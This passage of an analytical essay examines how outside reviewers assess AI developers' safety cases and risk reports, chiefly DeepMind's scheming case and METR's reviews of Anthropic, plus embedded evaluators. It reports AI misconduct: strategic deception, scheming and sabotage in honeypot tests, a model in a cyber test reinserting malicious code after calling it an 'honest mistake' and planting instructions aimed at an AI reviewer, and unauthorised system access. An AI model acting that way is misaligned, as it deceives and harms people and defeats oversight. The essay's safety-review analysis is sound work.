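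DeepMind did rely on the argument to some extent, however. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5 cited the test results as evidence that the risk of severe harm was low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) repeated the argument for the next model, which solved three of eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind answered that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Since DeepMind used the argument to discount such a serious finding, the argument deserves strict review, even if the tests had no formal role in the release decision.

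The reviewers had also warned that the case could quickly become outdated. It relies on models lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to improve some of these, such as planning and understanding the model's surroundings, because they make a better product. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported success rates of almost 100% on three awareness tests that no earlier model had solved consistently. Results on the other tests were uneven, and DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the alert threshold.

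DeepMind does not seem to have published a reply to the review. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, six days before the date on the review, gives these abilities a more formal role. A model with enough stealth and situational awareness now reaches a "tracked capability level", and DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk, so it is now more important that tests like these can detect the abilities. DeepMind also acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

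The original safety case did not address whether models tend to scheme when they have the chance. DeepMind researchers took up that question in May 2026. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. Such evidence will matter more as models become too capable for a safety case to rely on an inability argument.

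### What the method contributed

The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with helping them to find important problems. It helped them divide the work, gave them a place to record each doubt, and exposed missing side-claims, such as a reason to think that the tests resemble real sabotage. But much of what they found did not come from using this method. Checking the argument's form would not have revealed that the claim about human oversight was open to challenge or that nine of the tests were so similar. They needed to know about CrowdStrike for the first and had to read the tests closely for the second.

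Judging by the team's own records, experienced readers could have found much of this without the structured method. Members wrote down their doubts after the first reading, and their combined lists already included many of the later findings. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more. At the end, the team went back to those lists and found significant points that the structured review had not developed, including that the safety case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do. This favours the holistic view, but the members had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, which may have affected how they read the paper.

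DeepMind had raised ten of the 20 defeaters on the published list, and the reviewers added the other ten. The reviewers also objected to how DeepMind had handled its own ten. Phuong and colleagues had called those doubts important but said the case would hold for the near future, without estimating the risk or explaining why it was acceptable. A holistic reviewer might have accepted that judgement from people who knew the model well. Under Assurance 2.0, that judgement leaves the case incomplete. The stricter rule seems right here, because a reader cannot tell whether DeepMind had answered the doubts or only listed them.

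No second team reviewed the same safety case without the method, so the review cannot show how much the method added. Bloomfield also has an interest in the method's success.

### Recommendations and timing

Most of the advice to developers concerns information the reviewers lacked. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, define the system and the harm, identify the weakest parts of the argument, and say what would make the case lapse. They also want details of the tests and examples of what the model did in them. They recommend that the company, rather than named employees, sign the case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise colleagues' work and to have their own criticised.

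Reviewers should assess the dangers themselves before they read the developer's assessment, so that they don't just adopt its list. They should also expect several rounds of questions and answers. If the team had been in closer contact with the developer, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending weeks reconstructing it.

One round of review took four person-months. Phuong and colleagues had expected the safety case to cover immediate successor models for about four months, but the review appeared eleven months after the safety case. By then, DeepMind had released two newer Pro models.

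## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has worked much more closely with Anthropic. It published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, the first on the same day as the report it covered.

METR's reviewers don't set out to show that a case fails. They ask whether they agree with it, and mostly they question the company until they can answer. Their reviews are therefore a good record of holistic expert judgement applied to frontier AI. For four of the five, METR saw evidence beyond the risk report itself:

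| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR saw | Verdict | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot sabotage report | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose very low sabotage risk | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agrees | The models might hide bad aims without ever putting them into words |
| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Agrees | Alignment tests may miss problems, partly because the model can recognise tests |
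| May 2026, automated research | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate | A staff survey cannot show that the risk is very low |
| November 2026, automated research | Risk is low, and research has not yet doubled in speed | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Agrees that catastrophic risk was low | Research may already have doubled in speed |

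### How METR reaches a verdict

METR's first review shows the method in most detail. It covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". They considered nine ways a model could prepare a later catastrophe, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. They also gave three general reasons for thinking that Opus 4 would not do so: it is unreliable at complex tasks, can't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

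In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR picked out 16 claims from this argument and asked up to three questions about each. Has Anthropic explained the evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more? Does the reasoning support the claim? Does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from other sources? Because the last question is separate, METR can accept a claim while criticising the argument for it.

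METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad motives may learn to leave them out, which would make its written reasoning poor evidence that it has none. A reviewer who checked only the logic of the argument would not have found this problem.

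METR accepted that Opus 4 would struggle to hide a complicated plan without writing any of it down. Its main disagreement was with the claim that the model also needs written reasoning to conceal a simple aim or to notice that it is in a test. Anthropic had replied to a related worry, that the model had learned to hide cheating during training, by pointing out that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had become rarer at the same rate as the cheating itself. METR answered that it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its cheating, so the evidence might have looked much the same whether or not the model was doing so.

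Even so, METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, given experience with earlier models and the limited capabilities of Opus 4, so its agreement rested partly on an inability argument.

METR states its confidence in words rather than numbers. It said that its main disagreement "slightly reduced" its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but did not say how confident it was before or after. It also uses risk ratings loosely, calling the sabotage risk "low" in the summary of its review and "very low" in the body. Anthropic treats these as different ratings, and moved its misalignment rating from one to the other in August 2026.

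METR advised Anthropic to say which evidence would change the conclusion if it were removed. In March 2026, METR did something similar for its own verdict, saying it would be less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

METR's record-keeping also improved. An earlier draft of its first review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, so the published review listed only three significant issues and nine minor ones. In March and May 2026, METR published one review of the report it had originally received and another that took Anthropic's revisions into account, and told readers to rely on the first of these. Outsiders can now compare the two to see what METR found before Anthropic responded.

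### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its argument

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. A model that could do research by itself might greatly speed up the development of dangerous technology, including more powerful AI. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research in the fields that matter, and that this was enough to consider the risk low. It treated AI research as an early proxy for the other fields.

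Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy could no longer reveal the model's limits, because its scores were too high. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several faults in this survey:

- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
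- Five of the 16 people at first gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
- The survey form described itself as a main input on "ruling out or in" a capability level, and a heading above the key question mentioned abilities "that we don't expect to see".

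If all 16 people had thought there was a 45% chance, they would all have ticked the most reassuring box, so the survey can't distinguish a very low risk from a substantial one. Anthropic also followed up only on the alarming answers, so it would not have found out if somebody had ticked "unlikely" by mistake. METR considered this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard.

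METR also objected that low risk does not follow from full automation of research being far off. A model that writes all the code, runs all the experiments and analyses the results could speed up AI development enormously, even if it designs no research programme.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but was uncertain whether this inability was enough to make the risk low. Under Assurance 2.0, a reviewer who gave these answers could not accept the case. The claim METR was uncertain about is the side-claim that connects the evidence to the conclusion, so the reviewer would mark the conclusion "unsupported".

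METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because people had by then used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. In the original version of its review, METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

The survey may have contributed little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that the model has the dangerous ability at 10%. She judges the survey results to be twice as likely if the model lacks the ability, which lowers the chance to about 5%. She then judges months of uneventful use to be 20 times as likely if the model lacks it, which lowers the chance to about 0.3%. Without the survey, she would have ended up at about 0.6%. Either figure might count as very low, and nearly all of the reassurance comes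 from evidence that was not in Anthropic's report.

#### Why a true conclusion is not enough

Even if the conclusion was true, the argument matters, mainly because a developer needs it before releasing the model. Evidence from months of public use isn't available at that point, and collecting it means running the risk in question. METR's May verdict supports the belief that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but it does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for that belief in February.

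A sound argument can also be reused. If Anthropic had found a reliable way to measure whether a model can automate research, it could have applied that method to the next model, which was more capable. (METR states that its review does not cover Claude Mythos Preview.) A conclusion that is correct by luck is not evidence about the next model. In Kaas and Habli's terms, Anthropic had a true belief but had not shown that a reliable process produced it.

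METR was nevertheless right to use the outside evidence. A reviewer who knew that the model had been harmless for months and left this out would give a less accurate verdict. As Haack argued about courts, people should judge a conclusion on all the evidence. They also need to judge the developer's case separately. METR did both in the same sentence, though a developer could still quote only the first half.

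METR's severity scale does not clearly separate flaws in a report's argument from doubts about its conclusion. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion or makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR found the argument inadequate but recorded no critical issues, because outside evidence led it to agree with the conclusion. It acknowledged that without that evidence it might have called some of the same faults critical. A reader who skims the ratings would therefore think better of the argument than METR did. A separate rating for how badly a fault damages the argument, whether or not the conclusion is true, would fix this.

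### Four reasons for "very unlikely"

Anthropic's August 2026 report has a much more elaborate argument about misalignment. One of its claims is that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic says that its alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment unlikely, and that the training of the current models and experiments with deliberately harmful training each make it somewhat unlikely.

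Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can check its reasoning, but they must rely on the company's description of the evidence. They could not have discovered a mistake like the 2025 one about training pressure, which was found because METR asked for more information.

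The reasoning needs checking because none of the four reasons establishes "very unlikely" by itself. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the model has the problem, and thinks each reason is three times as likely to hold if it doesn't. If the four reasons are independent, her probability falls to about 0.3%, but if they amount to only two independent reasons, it falls to nearly 3%. They may well overlap, since a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would distort the alignment assessment, and earlier models that did the same would make the company's past experience look better than it was. Anthropic lists this awareness of being tested as one limitation of its argument. It also printed Claude's review of the assessment, which is weak evidence if the worry is that Claude is hiding something.

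Mowshowitz complains more broadly in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points, then forgets the concessions and leaves its conclusions unchanged. The rules of Assurance 2.0 are meant to prevent this habit. He also finds it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that Anthropic kept its "low" rating for automated research but held it with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had saturated.

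### The twofold threshold

By August, Anthropic had a numerical threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force from July. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work, and if AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to, say, more computing power. Because the threshold is based on speed, it covers the situation METR had described in May, in which AI greatly accelerates research without fully automating it.

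Anthropic reported in August that it had not met the threshold, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

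METR used figures in the private report to calculate the speed-up implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. Anthropic had described the speed-up as less than two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave very different impressions. A year's progress takes six months at twice the old speed, and only about three days longer at 1.97 times the old speed.

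Nobody can measure research speed nearly that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, examined how fast the company was progressing by the autumn. According to Brinsa, its main analysis used a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allowed only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

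#### What the number depends on

The result also depends on the choice of models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. One version had a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and dprkay thought it matched the data quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, whereas this version combines a jump with faster progress afterwards.

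The estimated speed-up also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was relatively slow for Anthropic, but the threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20% faster than the average METR used, a speed-up of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster progress. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, while Anthropic's staff had no consensus. If progress has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. On Cotra's summary, that would probably count as crossing the threshold, because overall progress has doubled and AI is the main reason. It would not count if the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace.

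Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also argues that for overall progress to double, researchers must be sped up by far more than a factor of two. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Improving algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour from researchers. She raises this to perhaps ten times,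 because new ideas get harder to find.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but her estimate has a wide margin, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure for one company in one month can be two, three, nine or twelve, depending on what somebody counts, so a threshold of "two" is meaningless until a developer specifies what it is counting.

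#### What the number settled

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold with the models it had by July 15, but agrees that catastrophic risk from those models was low. These conclusions are consistent because the threshold concerns the speed of a company's research, and a company can develop models twice as fast without any of its current models being able to cause a catastrophe.

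The number did not decide METR's verdict, and it should not have. A change from 1.97 to 2.03 would hardly have altered METR's judgment of whether the models were dangerous. The number was still useful because Anthropic had committed itself to a definition. METR could say exactly where its reading differed, and critics could argue about baselines and causes instead of about whether progress was "dramatic". Anthropic has since written in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

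METR's team mostly judged that progress was about twice as fast, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised this as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without giving that range. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conveyed the uncertainty better when he said that AI is speeding up the company's research but it's hard to say exactly how much. Readers could do little to judge the estimate for themselves, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

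### Do later events test the verdicts?

The cybersecurity incident at UK AISI happened in late July 2026, after the period the August report covers and before its publication. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

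According to XenoSpectrum, in the worst run an outside developer noticed that the code Mythos 5 had submitted was malicious and warned others. Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to fix it, and then tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until the run reached its length limit. In five of the other eight runs, it expected an AI to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the reviewer.

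The attack does not refute a rating of "low" for catastrophic risk, since nothing catastrophic happened and even a low risk allows for worse. It bears more directly on the smaller claims in Anthropic's argument. It fits the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, because a stranger saw through it. But it counts against the claim that the expected harm from known kinds of misalignment is low. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says that earlier system cards had described both problems. A known problem had therefore led a model to attack real people, so readers should expect more harm from known problems than they did before.

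METR published its review of the misalignment argument three days before Anthropic and UK AISI released their analyses. Its reviewers had only the August report on which to base their verdict.

METR said its confidence in its March 2026 verdict on Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real system during a test in January. METR's statement was still accurate, because the incident happened in testing, not public use. But Anthropic did not notice it for about seven months, so "no major incidents" meant only that nobody had found one.

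Anthropic's own assurances have failed more clearly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a safeguard against helping with biological weapons did not run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February risk report came out during this gap. METR had not reviewed the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, so the failure doesn't count against METR's judgement, but it shows that a reviewer's agreement with one section of a risk report is not evidence that the other sections are right.

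The absence of a catastrophe after any of METR's five reviews is weak evidence that its method works. Treating the reviews as five independent trials is generous, because they cover overlapping models. Even then, by the reasoning behind the rule of three, the record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a catastrophe risk of up to 45% each time. If the risk had been 20% each time, there would still have been about a one in three chance of no catastrophe across all five. A reviewer who wrote "low" on every report without opening it would have the same record. To show that its judgement has value, METR would have to give worse verdicts to riskier systems, and it has not yet disagreed with a report's bottom-line conclusion.

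The reviewers' smaller claims are easier to test, and their record on these is mixed. In March, METR suspected that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected. The January incident supports this suspicion, though it was more serious than the low-severity cases METR had in mind. In October 2025, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents, which was good advice given what the company later missed. But Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research substantially, and then found that progress had roughly doubled.

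METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic make more predictions about its models, so that surprises would show up. METR could do the same in its own reviews, for example by giving a probability that someone will discover a serious unreported incident within a year, or that the company will revise a particular rating. People could then score METR's judgement on events that happen often enough to provide a track record.

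## Whether expert reviewers can be relied on

No reviewer of AI safety cases, including METR, has a long enough record to show how good its judgement is. Older industries have a longer record, including a well-documented disaster in which the manufacturer, the customer and an independent adviser had all accepted a bad safety case.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, probably because escaped fuel had reached a hot-air pipe. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, finished the year before, that was meant to find such hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

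BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed it without having read BAE's reports. The dangerous pipework had been in the aircraft for decades. Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

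The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks such failures stem from the task people are given. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead, as engineers do when they start from a possible accident and work backwards to its causes. Suppose a developer claims that it can shut a model down within seven days of a novel attack. A reviewer who asks whether the evidence supports this claim will read the report of the shutdown drill, but one who looks for ways the shutdown could overrun will ask what happens if the only person who can authorise it is on a long flight.

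Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod shows what happens when people do the work badly. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, had already warned in *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008) that some safety cases were written to justify a finished design, and that too few people had the skill to challenge them. The defenders' reply is a fair defence of the idea but a weaker one of the practice, because if companies under pressure predictably write safety cases badly, regulators can't treat each bad one as an exception.

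A better reply is that a safety case can include much of what Leveson advises, as Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters does. Somebody still has to argue that the system is safe, because a determined critic can find fault with any system, and a critic who finds nothing may not have looked hard enough. Adversarial reviewers can also be biased towards finding fault. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case used Knight Capital's trading loss as an example of severe harm, although the loss was less than half the team's own threshold.

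METR has both assessed a company's conclusions and looked for flaws in companies' monitoring systems. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it agreed in November 2026 that catastrophic risk was low, though in May it had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also lists two exercises in which testers spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in March 2026 and at OpenAI in October, and found new vulnerabilities both times. These results fit Leveson's argument, but the comparison isn't fair, because almost any monitoring system has some vulnerability, while Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low may have been true.

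### How many flaws do reviewers find?

There is very little direct evidence on how well reviewers find flaws in safety arguments. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) draws partly on a survey of real safety arguments that found errors such as hasty generalisation and the omission of key evidence. So flawed arguments do get into finished documents. But the survey can't show what share of the fallacies a reviewer would catch, because nobody knew how many there were in total.

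Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) spent a year studying the broader question for NASA, in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*. They surveyed more than 50 publications, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and identified seven benefits that people claim for assurance cases. Most of the support for these benefits came from experience and plausible reasoning rather than controlled comparisons. This evidence has some value, because experienced engineers notice when a method helps them, but a safety reviewer would reject roughly the same kind of evidence if a developer offered it for a critical system.

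Measuring how much reviewers miss requires planting flaws for them to find, as medical researchers have done with journal articles. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of several papers and enrolled 607 reviewers from the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors. Training made little difference to how many they found.

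If each reviewer has a 29% chance of catching any given error, and they work independently, three reviewers will catch about 64% of the errors, and it takes nine to catch 95%. These figures are optimistic, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching an obvious error and a 7% chance of catching a subtle one, and there are equal numbers of both. The average is still about 29%, but nine reviewers will now catch only 74% of the errors, including nearly all the obvious ones and less than half of the subtle ones.

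Reviewers of a safety case can question the developer, and they may spend weeks on the case instead of the afternoon they might spend on a medical paper. But AI safety has nothing comparable to medicine's settled ideas about what makes a good trial.

An experiment on software requirements suggests that reviewers find more faults when each has a specific procedure for finding one class of fault. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, had 48 graduate students look for known faults in teams of three, using such procedures, a general checklist or no particular method. Those with specific procedures found the most, and the checklist was no better than having no method. When the teams met, they discovered some new faults but dropped about as many that a member had already found alone.

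This counts in favour of dividing a case up and giving each reviewer particular doubts to pursue, and somewhat against relying on a panel's discussion to find flaws. It has no bearing on whether discussion helps people weigh the flaws they have found, which is the main reason holistic reviewers want it. The participants were also students reading a requirements document, so the result may not hold for engineers judging a safety argument.

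### What reviewers may see and publish

Reviewers can't find flaws in what a company doesn't show them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's agents, which broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The problem arose well before release, so outsiders who tested only the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

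In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal access. The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes their access as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require some redactions.

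OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own assignment and terms: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor and company | What the assessor examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk in general, with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
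| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with scoped access and possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, selected tests, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

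Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, controls what its report says, subject to restrictions, and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its staff can read models' unedited reasoning and some of OpenAI's safety case documents. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and hear disputes.

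The rule about internal-only models is the most troubling of these terms. Transluce will study at least one such model, and if Apollo is right about where the dangers arise, that model could yield the most important results. The board committee would learn of them and the public would not. (OpenAI might release the model later, but by then the company would have been using it for some time.)

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions. OpenAI isn't allowed to request a redaction simply because a finding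 is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody forced it to, but he points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Transluce says its access doesn't amount to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

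### How independent is an embedded reviewer?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

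Gyges is right about authority. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, and she can order it to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish. It is harder to tell whether the social ties matter. They don't show that METR got any particular review wrong, and METR publicly contradicted Anthropic over whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed. Money seems a smaller concern, since METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the six months to August 2026 and took no payment from Anthropic for its work on research speed. But METR depends on Anthropic for the access that gives its reviews most of their value, and a reviewer in that position may soften a criticism without meaning to.

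The doubts extend beyond METR. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report, raises concerns about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. The QinetiQ case also suggests that access is not enough, since QinetiQ had access to BAE's reports.

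### A verdict without its evidence

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows that an embedded reviewer can learn a great deal, though little of it may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

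Anthropic let METR publish its headline estimate, that progress had roughly doubled in speed, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

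Redaction on this scale was new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in the report that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond any exceptions it noted.

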